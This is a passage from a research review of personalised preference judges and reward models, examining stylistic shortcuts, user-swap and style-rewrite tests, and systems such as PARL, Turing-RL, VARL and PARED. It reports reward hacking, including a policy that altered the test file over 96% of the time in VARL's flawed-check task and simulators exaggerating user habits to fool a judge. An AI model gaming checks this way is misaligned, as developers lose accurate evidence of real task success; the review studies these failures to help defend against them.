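The largest gains are over models that were never trained to imitate users' texts. Against the generator with only supervised fine-tuning, the lead halved on Amazon, stayed the same on Reddit and grew by three points on headlines. The comparison is imperfect because the untrained rubrics cover far fewer users. Still, this pattern is what one would expect if training mainly taught the rubric writer to recognise untuned model output.

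The Reddit results show that the rubrics measure more than shared words. Posts from the generator trained with GRPO alone shared more words with users' real posts than the fine-tuned generator's did (ROUGE-1 of 0.343 against 0.326), but only 26.8% of them passed, compared with 76.0% of the fine-tuned generator's. Optimising for overlap may have taught the model to use the right words without changing its usual style. However, the fine-tuned generator's posts also scored higher on similarity in meaning to users' posts, so they may have been better imitations in other ways too.

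A comparison between two of the generators makes it harder to argue that the rubrics mostly capture personal detail. The fine-tuned generator and the prompted one start from the same model, and both see four of the user's past texts. The only difference is that the fine-tuned one was also trained on texts from all the users together, about 16,000 reviews for Amazon. This training closed 91% of the gap between the prompted model and the users on Amazon, 85% on Reddit and 95% on headlines. One model serves every user, so much of what it learned is probably common to them, such as how customers write reviews. It may also have learned to use the past texts in its prompt better, in which case part of the improvement is personal.

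Research on imitation suggests that prompted models fall short in both respects. For each of 400 everyday authors, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, gave models five of the author's texts and a summary of the text to write. On Reddit posts, an authorship model attributed 50–66% of the imitations to the same person as the real post. GPTZero, a detector of machine-written text, classified every real post as human but at most 21% of the imitations. It almost never classified Reddit posts from OpenAI's models as human, so some of this gap may reflect bias in the detector. Since prompted output differs from the user's writing in both personal style and signs of machine writing, a judge could reach PARL's large gaps using either.

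Fine-tuning can make a model's writing both harder to detect and more faithful to an author's style. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, a detector flagged 97% of prompted imitations of literary authors as machine-written, but only 3% after the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on an author's complete works. Readers with training in creative writing judged the fine-tuned excerpts more faithful to the author's style than imitations by expert human writers about 74% of the time, and general readers did so about 80% of the time. By analogy, PARL's fine-tuned generators may pass because they actually write more like the user. But in that study each model learned from a single author's books, not from thousands of people.

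A smaller study, *Small Is Enough* (Chakravorty, 2026), found that fine-tuning reduced signs of machine writing more than it restored a writer's own style. Chakravorty had language models paraphrase paragraphs from one scientist's papers, then trained four small models to turn the paraphrases back into the originals. Five language models rated the rewritten paragraphs 22% less machine-like than the paraphrases, on average. But a classifier trained to separate the scientist's paragraphs from paraphrases gave the rewritten ones a probability of only 0.51 to 0.53 of being the scientist's. Their sentence lengths and punctuation were barely closer to the scientist's than those of the paraphrases. The study covers only one person's formal prose, so it shows only that fine-tuning can have this result.

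Some of PARL's results suggest that its rubrics capture personal style. A pure detector of machine text would not need the user's history, yet without it the strongest generator outscored the users. The rubrics also vary widely in meaning after training, as one would expect of checklists for different people, whereas PARL-0's are much alike. But history changed the Amazon lead by only 4.4 points, compared with a 66-point gap between users' reviews and unpersonalised ones. Qiu and colleagues do not report how often unpersonalised reviews passed when the rubric writer had no history. That figure would show how much of the 66-point gap depends on knowledge of the user. Swapping checklists between users would be another useful control.

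The results are therefore consistent with a large component that separates human from machine writing and a smaller one that depends on the user. Either component could explain the few points by which users lead the best fine-tuned generators.

### What the rubrics look like

PARL's prompt steers the rubrics towards style. For reviews, PARL instructs the model to focus on how the user writes rather than on which items they reviewed. The prompt lists features such as sentence structure, vocabulary and tone, but it also allows rubrics about which aspects of an item the user emphasises. One sample rubric in the Reddit prompt is about inconsistent capitalisation, and one in the review prompt is about section headings in capitals. Reinforcement learning can then select only from the kinds of rubric the model proposes.

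The paper's example is a customer who gave *Justice League* five stars under the headline "great movie for the collection and comes with digital code". It shows three rubrics for this customer:

- The review uses casual language, with frequent contractions and informal expressions such as "cool as heck".
- The sentences are short to medium in length and often run on, with commas or conjunctions in place of formal punctuation.
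- The review judges films by entertainment value, pacing and suitability for families, without deep analysis of plot, direction or cinematography.

The customer's review begins "anything with Superman is a favorite of mine" and dismisses the "bunch of jerks" who disagree. The film impressed the customer because they grew up with black-and-white televisions that had dials, and they consider thirteen dollars a steal. The model's review repeats the headline, then praises an engaging story, a strong cast and action that is "well-choreographed and visually stunning". It also lists the digital code as a plus and calls the disc a must-have for any DC fan.

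The first two rubrics easily separate these reviews. The customer writes "there's" and "I'm" and lets sentences run on, while the model uses no contractions and punctuates correctly. But the same rubrics would separate many casual reviewers from many models. The third rubric is closest to a preference, since it concerns what the customer looks for in a film, but it distinguishes the reviews least. Both reviews judge the film mainly as entertainment, and neither analyses it in depth or mentions families.

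None of the three rubrics mentions the most personal parts of the customer's review, the old televisions and the price. Those details may never recur, so a filter that requires consistency would remove them. If the model rewrote its review with contractions and looser punctuation, the result might pass all three rubrics without explaining why this customer enjoyed the film.

More generally, training rubrics to discriminate can make them better at picking the right response but less accurate about what makes it right. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) first taught a model to write rubrics for ordinary requests by imitating a stronger model. They then applied GRPO, rewarding a set of rubrics only if a fixed judge using it scored the preferred response above the rejected one. The judge became better at predicting preferences, but the rubrics agreed less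 with those written by experts. Their training pairs at least recorded which response was preferred, whereas PARL's record only who wrote each text.

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that only users can define their own preferences and describe PARL as a proxy. No user in their experiments rated a response or read a checklist, so the results can't show whether users would choose the texts that PARL passes. They might not, since the writers studied by Röttger and colleagues usually preferred the AI paragraph to their own.

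## Stylistic shortcuts and the tests that reveal them

A preference judge takes a shortcut when it scores responses by a feature that separates its training classes but is not what the developer wants the judge to measure. Shortcuts in general reward models are usually easy to name. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* gives verbosity, an agreeable tone and sycophancy as examples.

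Personal writing is harder because the user's style may be what the judge should measure. The judge can reasonably measure the *Titanic* customer's use of contractions if the drafts will go out under the customer's name, but not if the customer only wants something to read.

A generally human-sounding style is a shortcut because a judge can reward it without knowing anything about the customer. Length and formatting can also be shortcuts, or they can reflect what the customer wants. A customer whose reviews are always three sentences long may well want short drafts. But if the judge favours short drafts for everyone, because people tend to write less than models do, it is using a shortcut that happens to be right about this customer. Since a shortcut can produce the right verdict, a developer can't detect it from individual verdicts, and has to change the user, the style or the generator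 and check whether the scores respond as they should.

### Why training finds shortcuts

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) works out when preference training gives weight to features that don't affect people's preferences. The analysis covers DPO for models whose log-probabilities depend on a weighted sum of features. The loss for these models has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss for a judge whose score is a weighted sum, so the analysis also applies to such a judge.

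Suppose the score uses one feature that matters to the user and one spurious feature that doesn't. In each training pair, let $d_r$ be the winner's value of the real feature minus the loser's, and let $d_s$ be the same difference for the spurious feature. If margins are small, the judge ends up giving the spurious feature a weight of roughly

$$w_s \approx \frac{2\big(\mathbb{E}[d_r^2]\,\mathbb{E}[d_s] - \mathbb{E}[d_r d_s]\,\mathbb{E}[d_r]\big)}{\mathbb{E}[d_r^2]\,\mathbb{E}[d_s^2] - \mathbb{E}[d_r d_s]^2}$$

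One cause of a non-zero weight is mean spurious bias, a difference between winners and losers in the average amount of the spurious feature. In the earlier example, contractions appeared in 80% of the customer's reviews and 20% of the model's, while remarks on pacing appeared in 60% and 50%. If the customer cares only about pacing, the average difference is 0.6 for the spurious feature and 0.1 for the real one. The first training step changes each weight in proportion to its average difference, so contractions gain six times as much weight as pacing. The formula gives final weights of about 1.75 for contractions and 0.19 for pacing. The exact weights are 2.77 and 0.41, which are the differences in the earlier table between a review with the feature and the same review without it. The approximation is too low because these margins are not small, but it correctly gives contractions by far the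 larger weight.

The other cause is correlation between the real and spurious features, which can matter even when winners and losers have equal amounts of the spurious one. Suppose that reviews discussing pacing tend to be long, and that the customer discusses pacing more often than the model does, but the customer's and the model's reviews are the same length on average. The customer must then write more briefly than the model when covering the same points. The judge learns this difference and penalizes length, although the customer may not care about length.

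The two terms in the formula cancel if people choose by the real feature alone, with the noise that the Bradley-Terry model assumes. A judge trained on enough such choices would give length no weight, even if length correlated strongly with pacing. User-versus-model pairs lack this protection because authorship determines the label.

Moya and colleagues also show that more data from the same source reduces only part of a trained model's error in use. The part that comes from having too few examples shrinks as data grows, but the part that comes from a change in the spurious features between training and use remains. A judge trained on user-versus-model pairs faces such a change when it has to rank two model drafts, because both mostly lack the signs of human authorship it learned to reward.

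Researchers tested whether a language model would rely on irrelevant features when choosing between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better. Building age, renovation year, chain tier, lobby size and number of employees did not, but they correlated with quality in the training data. After DPO, the model chose correctly 92% of the time on similar data, 74% when the researchers suppressed the correlation and 64% when they reversed it. In a test with a smaller neural network and invented features, accuracy under a reversed correlation was only about 25%, worse than guessing, and it stayed low as the training set grew. Adding pairs of equally good options that differed only in the irrelevant features reduced the problem. The researchers knew which features were irrelevant because they had designed the data, but nobody has a list of the features that are irrelevant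 to a real user.

### Shortcuts in existing judges

Reward models respond to the styles of particular language models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured this for five reward models and ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For each response $y$ to a prompt $x$, they calculated how typical it was of model $m$ compared with the other nine:

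$$\Delta_m(x,y) = \frac{\log P_m(y|x)}{\text{bytes}(y)} - \operatorname*{median}_{k \neq m} \frac{\log P_k(y|x)}{\text{bytes}(y)}$$

This is a log density ratio, like the one a discriminative judge learns, but it is divided by the length of the text and uses a panel of models instead of the single model that writes the negatives. Fein and colleagues correlated it with the reward across 4,800 responses to real users' prompts. The average correlation, ignoring its sign, was only about 0.1. But each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with some individual language models. Squaring these correlations suggests that similarity to one model's style accounts for 4% to 16% of the variation in how a reward model ranks responses.

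Some of this may be legitimate, because if one language model writes better answers than the rest, a good judge should favour text typical of it. The correlation can't separate the effect of better answers from that of a familiar style. But these reward models learned from ordinary preference data, and a model's style is a much more direct training signal for a judge whose training negatives all come from that model.

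The same study shows that trying to remove a shortcut can introduce its opposite. For each of a set of school mathematics problems, Fein and colleagues compared an incorrect answer with a short correct answer, averaging 171 words, and a long correct answer, averaging 477. An older reward model picked the correct answer far more often when it was long. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, were more likely to reject a correct answer when it was long.

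Judges of personalisation also rely on shortcuts. In *APM*, Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) had two Qwen3.5 models of very different sizes respond to 100 prompts without any information about a user. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b then rated the responses for quality and personalisation. It rated personalisation three times: with no user description, with a random list of attributes, and with an invented persona.

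| Response | Quality | Personalisation, no description | Personalisation, attributes | Personalisation, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27-billion-parameter model | 8.06 | 1.90 | 4.87 | 0.81 |
| 0.8-billion-parameter model | 4.98 | 1.55 | 3.41 | 0.68 |
| Larger model, told to write as if it knew the user | 6.46 | 8.89 | 5.48 | 1.78 |
| Larger model, told to be warm | 7.62 | 3.92 | 5.56 | 1.10 |

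The smaller model scored 16% to 30% lower on personalisation than the larger one. Neither could have personalised its responses, so the judge was presumably rewarding general quality. But quality can't explain why pretending to know the user raised the personalisation rating from 1.90 to 8.89, because the pretence lowered the quality rating. A description of the user made the judge less susceptible to the pretence, but the judge still rewarded it. The experiment covers only one judge, and some of its averages fall below 1 on a scale that supposedly starts at 1, so the exact effect sizes may be unreliable.

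Spohn and colleagues designed their benchmark so that such habits earn nothing. Each simulated user has a trait that shows in their prompts, such as enthusiasm. A hidden random mapping turns the trait into a preference for or against some quality in responses, such as persuasiveness. The judge rates only how persuasive a response is, and the benchmark adds or subtracts that rating depending on the user's preference. If the judge gives an unpersonalised response a rating of $J$, the expected reward is

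$$\tfrac{1}{2}J + \tfrac{1}{2}(-J) = 0$$

This holds however biased the judge is. When the team applied a similar balanced score to the four kinds of response in the table, all four scored between 5.40 and 5.52, close to the scale's midpoint of 5.5. Real personalisation can still be detected. The best of the main methods, which predicted a preference from the user's earlier prompts, beat the unpersonalised response for 1.79 users for every one it lost. Knowing the user's true main preference raised this to 2.88. Because the preferences are arbitrary by design, the benchmark can test whether a system infers preferences but not whether real people hold them.

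In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had five language models each write personalised responses using facts about real users. Three human annotators and the same five models then compared these with generic responses on a five-point scale. The annotators found 54.6% of the personalised responses no better than the generic ones. All five models rated the personalised responses higher than the annotators did.

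The three open-weight judges tended to give higher ratings to responses that mentioned the user's attributes, as in "Given your interest in machine learning". Human annotators rated such responses only 0.03 points higher than others, and GPT-5.4 rated them 0.07 points lower. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated them 0.39 points lower, a much larger difference than the human annotators showed. Models that mentioned attributes more often in their own responses also rewarded mentions more when judging, with a rank correlation of 0.90, though across only five models.

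The annotators were not the users whose attributes they saw, and their ratings correlated with one another at only about 0.33. The best model judges reached about 0.37 with the human ratings, so there may be little room to do better on this data. A judge trained on user-written reviews would probably not learn this shortcut, because customers don't begin a review by telling themselves what their interests are. It would learn other shortcuts, depending on how its positive examples differ from its negative ones.

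### Swapping the user

The most direct test for a general human style is to replace the user's text with another person's text for the same task. Suppose a judge has the *Titanic* customer's past reviews. It gives the customer's own *Titanic* review 0.9, another customer's review of the film 0.7 and a model's review 0.3. The margin over the model then has two parts:

$$0.9 - 0.3 = (0.9 - 0.7) + (0.7 - 0.3)$$

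Only 0.2 of the 0.6 depends on which customer wrote the review, and the other 0.4 is a reward for writing like a customer. If the stranger's review also scored 0.9, the judge would only be detecting human text.

A developer can also keep both responses and replace the user's history with other users' histories. If the judge gives the same response a higher score by the same margin every time, it isn't using the history.

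A drop after the swap is harder to interpret, because another person's history usually covers other topics. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, measured how much this difference in topics matters. Their system sorted news articles into 15 categories using six earlier articles by the same author, so it was not a preference judge. They gave the trained system different histories and trained a separate version without any history.

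| History | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The author's own | 79.4% |
| Assembled from other authors' articles, matched on category and text similarity | 78.4% |
| A similar author's | 75.8% |
| A random author's | 69.2% |
| None, in the system trained with histories | 74.5% |
| None, in the system trained without them | 77.1% |

In the usual test, which swaps in a random author's history, the author's own history appears to be worth 10.1 points. The difference falls to 3.6 points with a similar author's history and 0.9 with the matched articles. Category labels without any article text reproduced 86% of the 10.1-point gap. With a random author's history, the system also scored well below the version that had learned to work without histories, so most of the drop came from misleading information. For authors absent from training, the advantage over a similar author's history was only 0.65 points,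 with an uncertainty range that included zero.

A fair swap for a judge of film reviews would therefore use another customer's review of the same film with the same star rating. A swapped history should come from someone who reviews similar films. The developer should also train a version of the judge without histories and test on users who were not in the training data. *Less Is Personal* (2026) applies a comparable range of replacements to personalised generators, from swapping whole profiles to replacing single records with another user's records of similar content.

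*UXBench Pro* (2026) runs a test close to a user swap on a judge. It compares responses that assistants wrote with and without a user's profile. An evaluator that couldn't see the profile preferred the response written without it in 62.5% of comparisons. When the evaluator saw the true profile, that share fell to 54.8%. Scrambling the profile removed 57% of this drop, so that much of it depended on the profile matching the user. The rest, about 3 percentage points, appeared even with the wrong information.

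Removing information about the user is a weaker test, but it can still be informative. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned reward models with 3 billion parameters, a plain Bradley-Terry model was the most accurate in all three topic areas, at 69% to 71%. Adding a description of the user lowered its accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 points, so most of what it had learned must have applied to people in general.

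No judge trained on user-versus-model pairs appears to have passed a user-swap test. Qiu and colleagues compare users' texts only with model output, so nobody knows how much of PARL's narrow lead over fine-tuned generators is specific to the user. PersRM-R1 included other authors' texts among its negatives, but its results don't separate them from the model-written ones.

### Rewriting the style

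A developer can also test whether the judge relies on style by having one model rewrite both the customer's review and the model's review in the same plain prose, keeping every point. If the judge still prefers the customer's version, it is responding to content, such as which of the film's flaws the review mentions. If its accuracy falls to 50%, it was relying on style.

A judge used for ghostwriting can rely on style as long as the style is the customer's own. To check this, the developer can rewrite the model's review twice, once in the customer's style and once in another customer's, and see how the judge's score changes. If both rewrites raise the score equally, the judge is rewarding human-sounding prose. If only the rewrite in the customer's style raises it, the judge has learned something about the customer, though it may be something the customer doesn't care about.

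Ma and colleagues tested for stylistic shortcuts in two ways on their benchmark, in which one model wrote both answers to every question. They first trained simple classifiers to pick the better answer from style alone. One used only the frequencies of 150 common function words, such as "the" and "of". The other used length, average sentence length, number of sentences, vocabulary variety and punctuation density. Neither classifier was right more than 65% of the time.

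Ma and colleagues had another model paraphrase every answer, changing both the wording and the sentence structure. This made the two answers in each pair less alike in wording, but the accuracy of six scalar reward models changed by at most 2.1 percentage points. They conclude that judges can't do well on the benchmark by relying on superficial cues.

The paraphrase test is good evidence that these judges don't depend on exact wording, but paraphrasing may leave length and level of detail largely intact, in which case a judge that favours detailed answers would still pass. The classifier result is less reassuring, because accuracy of 61% to 65% is well above chance and some of the reward models in the benchmark do no better. This shows that the benchmark's pairs contain cues a judge could use. The classifiers were trained on those pairs, however, so the reward models may not be using the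 same cues.

When the team gave Gemini-3-Flash the person's actual criteria, it chose correctly in 98% to 99% of pairs. The reward models therefore scored much lower because they had difficulty working out the criteria, not because the labels were noisy.

A style-only classifier would probably do much better than 65% on user-versus-model pairs. Reporting its accuracy next to the judge's would be useful. If a classifier that counts function words is right 90% of the time, a judge's 93% accuracy is little evidence that it has learned more than style.

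### Changing the generator

Another test uses negatives from models that supplied none of the training data. In the earlier example, a judge that only checks for contractions is right 80% of the time, counting ties as half, against a model that uses them in 20% of its reviews. With the same customer reviews, it is right only 52.5% of the time against a model that uses them in 75%.

A large drop like this means the judge had learned the first model's habits. Steady accuracy is more ambiguous, because language models share many habits and the judge may have learned those instead. The developer therefore needs a user swap as well. Including models fine-tuned on human text also helps, because they lack some of the usual signs of machine writing.

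Some direct evidence suggests that training on few generators encourages shortcuts. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compares DPO on preference data from a single pair of models with DPO on data from a larger pool of models, ranked by a separate judge. The prompts and the quality gap between better and worse responses were the same in both cases, so the results should have been similar if training picked up only quality. But the share of training pairs that the models ranked correctly differed by about 27%. The paper takes this as a sign that the models were exploiting features specific to the generators.

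User-versus-model data is especially prone to stylistic shortcuts when one model writes all the negatives. Using several generators helps only if they differ, and PARL's were all versions of Qwen3-8B. The style correlations that Fein and colleagues found are another reason to use several model families, since a judge's accuracy could change with a new family for reasons unrelated to the user.

### Comparing with real choices

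A judge could pass all of these tests by learning exactly how a user writes and still be wrong about what the user likes. Only the user's own choices can show whether the judge is right about that. The most informative are choices between two model drafts, where the judge can't use authorship as a clue, and cases in which the user prefers a draft to their own text. A judge that picks out the user's text nearly every time but does no better than chance when choosing between drafts has learned to recognise authorship.

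The comparison also needs a control, since a judge can agree with one person just because people tend to agree with each other. He, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a control much like a user swap in *PERSONAJUDGE*. They collected 4,200 judgments from 32 trained annotators, who compared pairs of chatbot responses for helpfulness or harmlessness and could also answer that neither was better. They then gave a language model one to eight of an annotator's past judgments and had it predict new ones. For the control, they gave the model other annotators' judgments instead.

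| Task | Target annotator's judgments | Other annotators' judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 47.7% | 45.0% |
| Helpfulness | 51.5% | 47.1% |

Guessing would give 33.3% accuracy. The differences of 2.8 and 4.4 points are statistically significant, so the model learned something about individuals, but most of its accuracy did not depend on whose judgments it saw. With no examples, it averaged 45.2% and 49.6% on a slightly larger set of items.

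He and colleagues also looked at cases where an annotator disagreed with the majority, which made up a little over a fifth of the data. Predicting the majority view would always be wrong in these cases. The model correctly predicted the annotator's answer about 36–37% of the time, which they count as evidence that it captured individual judgment. But a random choice among the three answers would be right 33% of the time, so the gain is small.

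Always predicting an annotator's most frequent answer was about as accurate as the model. The model scored 1.9 points lower on harmlessness and 4.2 points higher on helpfulness, but neither difference was statistically significant. Some annotators answer "neither" much more often than others, and their rates on the two tasks were closely correlated. A judge can therefore appear to predict a person's preferences when it has only learned how often that person answers "neither".

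The annotators' reasons helped more than anything else. After choosing, the annotators watched a replay of their work and explained their thinking aloud. Including these explanations in the examples raised average accuracy from 48.9% to 50.5% on harmlessness and from 50.1% to 53.7% on helpfulness, while including logs of their clicks and reading times lowered it. The best consistent setup, with eight explained examples, reached 58.1% on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness, compared with 48.2% and 50.0% for the same model without examples.

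Nobody asked the annotators to repeat their judgments later, so it isn't clear how accurate any judge could be. They were also assessing general helpfulness and harmlessness in responses to requests they had not written. To adapt the test to personal writing, researchers could ask the *Titanic* customer to choose between drafts of their next review, then check whether the judge predicts those choices better when given the customer's own history than when given the history of someone who reviews the same kind of films.

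## Training a model against the judge

Developers test a judge on existing texts, but when they use its score as a reward, the policy keeps writing new ones. Training makes high-scoring texts more common, along with any feature that the judge overvalues.

### Fixed and refitted judges

Suppose the judge has learned the density ratio exactly, with the original model's responses as negatives, and then stays fixed. As before, let $p(y|x)$ be the probability that the user writes $y$, and $q_0(y|x)$ the probability under the original model. The policy maximises the judge's score minus $\beta$ times a penalty for moving away from the original model. Rearranging the DPO formula gives the best possible policy:

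$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto q_0(y|x)\left(\frac{p(y|x)}{q_0(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At $\beta = 1$ this equals $p$, so the policy writes exactly as the user does. At smaller values it overshoots. For example, the *Titanic* customer uses contractions in 80% of reviews. If the model starts at 20%, the best policy uses them in 80% of its reviews at $\beta = 1$, in 98.5% at $\beta = 0.5$, and in all of them without a penalty. The four main systems below set $\beta$ to 0.01 or less. Their rewards are not exactly log ratios, and training usually stops before the policy reaches its optimum, but it still pushes the policy toward overshooting.

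This happens even when the judge makes no errors. In practice, the policy also starts to write texts unlike any the judge was trained on, and the judge's scores for them may be arbitrary. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, identifies this shift as a main trigger of reward hacking, in which a policy earns high rewards without doing what the developer wanted.

The usual remedy is to refit the judge on the policy's latest outputs. If the policy now uses contractions in 98.5% of its reviews, the refitted judge scores a review with contractions at log(0.8/0.985) = −0.21 and one without them at log(0.2/0.015) = +2.59. The reward now favours reviews without contractions, so the policy moves back towards 80%. But each refit moves the judge's boundary, so training can swing back and forth, and scores from different stages are not comparable. The survey also warns that a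 policy and its judge can settle into a form of reward hacking that is harder to detect.

### Turing-RL: an untrained judge

Wang and colleagues use a fixed judge in Turing-RL, their system for simulating users. The policy, Qwen3-8B, writes a person's next message to a chatbot or next comment in a Reddit thread. Its input is the conversation so far, a few of the person's earlier conversations or threads, and a short persona that another model wrote from those earlier examples. The team first fine-tunes the policy on real messages, then applies GRPO.

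The judge is Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger model that the team prompts but does not train. It sees the user's history and two messages in random order, one real and one generated, and rates from 1 to 7 which one the user wrote. A 1 means that the real message seems much more likely to be the user's, and a 7 means that the generated one does. The prompt tells the judge to consider what each message responds to, what its writer is trying to do, and how it is written. If the score is $s$, the reward is

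$$r = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}$$

A score of 4, which favours neither message, earns 0.5. A score of 5 earns 0.67, and the reward is capped there for scores of 6 and 7. The cap exists because people sometimes change the subject or write out of character, so a model's message could seem more like the user than the real one does by exaggerating the user's habits. Wang and colleagues saw this kind of exploitation in preliminary experiments. The cap removes only part of the incentive to exaggerate, because a 5 still earns more than a 4.

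A second safeguard penalizes messages that are too short or too long relative to the real one. On Reddit, the penalty applies to comments shorter than 80% or longer than 110% of the real comment. If the real comment has 100 words, a 60-word comment loses 0.11 and a 165-word comment loses 0.075. The maximum penalty is 0.25. In chat, the limits are 60% and 140%, and the maximum penalty is 0.4.

To test the result on people, the team recruited 360 participants. Each participant read the histories of ten users and, for each user, guessed which of two messages that user had written. The table shows how often participants picked the generated message. Each figure comes from 600 judgments and has a margin of error of about 0.05.

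| Training | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Fine-tuning, then a reward for matching the real message's content | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Fine-tuning, then Turing-RL | 0.57 | 0.50 |

A perfect simulator would score 0.50, because nobody could tell its messages from the user's. The score of 0.57 in chat means participants found the generated messages more like the user than the real ones, which the cap was supposed to discourage. The policy may have learned what a typical message from the user looks like and produced it too consistently.

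The 0.50 on Reddit is harder to interpret because it could mean either that the imitations were excellent or that participants were guessing. The reward for matching content also did just as well. Participants took about 43% longer over each Reddit judgment than over each chat judgment. In most conditions, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 was at least as accurate as participants at spotting the real message.

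The test also didn't include another user's messages, so it can't show whether the policy sounds like this user in particular or just like a person. In one comparison, the team gave the policy only the short persona, without the user's past messages. Its messages scored about as human-like as before in an automated evaluation, but their content was less similar to what the user really said. The judge may therefore have been rewarding fairly broad traits.

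The judge never changes, so its blind spots remain, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator could learn to exploit them. They evaluated the results with a different model, which helps only if the two models have different blind spots.

### VARL: a discriminator and a correctness check

VARL, the system in *Right in the Right Way* by Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), refits its judge throughout training and combines it with a check on whether the output is correct. The reward is

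$$R = c(y)\, D(\phi(y), x)$$

where $c(y)$ is 1 if the output passes the check and 0 otherwise, and $D$ is a discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person wrote it. An incorrect output earns nothing, however human it looks. The discriminator trains only on outputs that pass the check, so it can't identify the model by its mistakes.

The feature map $\phi$ determines the discriminator's input, so a developer can use it to hide features that would make easy shortcuts. For bug-fixing tasks, $\phi$ removes the model's reasoning and leaves the code. For stories, it replaces the text with another model's short description of the plot, style and tone.

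Damani and colleagues also work out what the reward encourages. Let $\rho(z)$ be the share of human outputs with features $z$, $\pi(z)$ the share among the policy's correct outputs, and $\alpha$ the share of the policy's outputs that are correct. If the discriminator is optimal for the current policy, the average reward is

$$\alpha\left(\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\Delta}{4}\right), \qquad \Delta = \sum_z \frac{\big(\rho(z) - \pi(z)\big)^2}{\rho(z) + \pi(z)}$$

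$\Delta$ is the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. It is 0 when they match and 2 when they don't overlap. If the contraction rate is 80% in one distribution and 20% in the other, $\Delta$ is 0.72, so a policy whose outputs are all correct earns 0.32 on average. Matching the human rate would raise its average to 0.5, the highest possible.

Of the four versions of the reward that Damani and colleagues compared, only the plain probability avoids two problems with the log ratio, the more obvious choice. The log ratio's average is negative until the two distributions match, so multiplying it by the pass rate would penalize a policy for being correct more often. It also has no upper or lower limit, so a single unusual output could dominate an update. The result requires the discriminator to keep up with the policy. With a frozen discriminator, the plain probability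 would favour producing the highest-scoring features every time.

The team tested VARL on three tasks. In the first, the policy trained on 22,000 faulty Python programs, each with a human repair. VARL raised the share of working repairs from 50% to 65%, about as much as training on correctness alone did. But the model trained on correctness alone tended to rewrite programs from scratch, despite instructions not to, while the model trained with VARL made edits about as small as people's.

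In the second task, writing stories, the "correctness" check was whether a language model preferred the generated story to a human one. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, as judged by a different, stronger model. Training on the check alone raised it slightly more, but over half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of human stories. About 30% of the stories from this method were overwritten, which was rare for every other method. When the discriminator read whole stories instead of descriptions, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories swung widely during training.

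The third task had a deliberately flawed check. The policy had to combine some numbers to reach a target and return its solution with an unchanged test file, but it could also pass by altering the test. After training on the check alone, the policy altered the test over 96% of the time, even with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With VARL it did so about 1% of the time, and the share of puzzles it actually solved rose from 20% to 60%. Altered tests briefly became common around the thirtieth step, then almost disappeared. The team thinks this happened because the discriminator had by then learned to recognise them as the model's work. This protection depends on the examples, which were written by OpenAI's o4-mini. Altered tests appeared in 10% of them, and if they had appeared in most, the discriminator would have rewarded the policy for altering the test.

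Personal writing has no equivalent of a test that a program must pass, so the most relevant VARL result for a preference judge may be the one from training with only the discriminator. On bug fixing, the model trained this way learned to make small edits but did not produce more working repairs. The discriminator had learned what human repairs look like but not what makes them work. Similarly, a policy trained only against a preference judge might copy the form of the *Titanic* customer's reviews but miss what makes a review useful to that customer.

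### PARED: eight named features

PARED, a system by Wiliński and colleagues, restricts the judge much further. It reduces each response to eight numbers: a helpfulness rating and a harmlessness rating from a language model, the shares of five topics, and the length. A logistic model weighs these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, 44 terms in all, to estimate how likely a response is to be one of the demonstrations. The reward is the logarithm of that probability. Anyone can read the weights, and the judge can't use punctuation or spelling except through their effect on the ratings. It also can't learn any preference that the eight numbers don't capture.

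GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations, answering each of 2,000 requests twice, once under instructions for an adult audience and once under stricter instructions for children. PARED fits a separate judge to each audience and trains one policy that is told which audience to address. The experiments therefore test whether a judge can learn a group's requirements from examples, not whether it can learn individual taste or human style.

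These are the judges described earlier that recognised demonstrations well but were poor at ranking one model's responses against each other. Their AUC, the probability that a random demonstration scores above a random model response, was 0.833 for adults and 0.910 for children. When they picked one of 16 responses, their picks won 58.2% of decided comparisons overall, 62.7% for children and 54.1% for adults. The adult figure is not clearly better than chance.

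Wiliński and colleagues suggest that the 16 responses were too similar for the choice to matter much. Another of their tests points to a second explanation. In the main test, GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations and GPT-OSS-20B wrote the other responses. When GPT-5.1 wrote both, with and without the audience instructions, the AUC for the two audiences together fell from 0.875 to 0.676. Much of the judges' apparent skill therefore came from differences between the two models, even though the judges saw only eight numbers.

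PARED was still useful for training. The table shows how often each trained policy beat its original model according to Gemini 2.5 Flash, leaving out ties.

| Training on 4,000 demonstrations | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 51.7% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| Fine-tuning, then the two ratings as the reward | 73.8% | 75.9% |
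| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% | 61.8% |

Qwen did best with PARED after fine-tuning. Maximising the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings made the fine-tuned model worse, so how the demonstrations combined the features seems to have mattered. For Gemma, maximising the ratings worked much better than PARED.

Closer imitation doesn't explain the gain from adding PARED to the fine-tuned Qwen model. The distance between the policy's features and those of the demonstrations roughly tripled during that stage, although it started very small. Gemini may have preferred the new responses for reasons unrelated to the demonstrations, such as their style or length.

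### The length study

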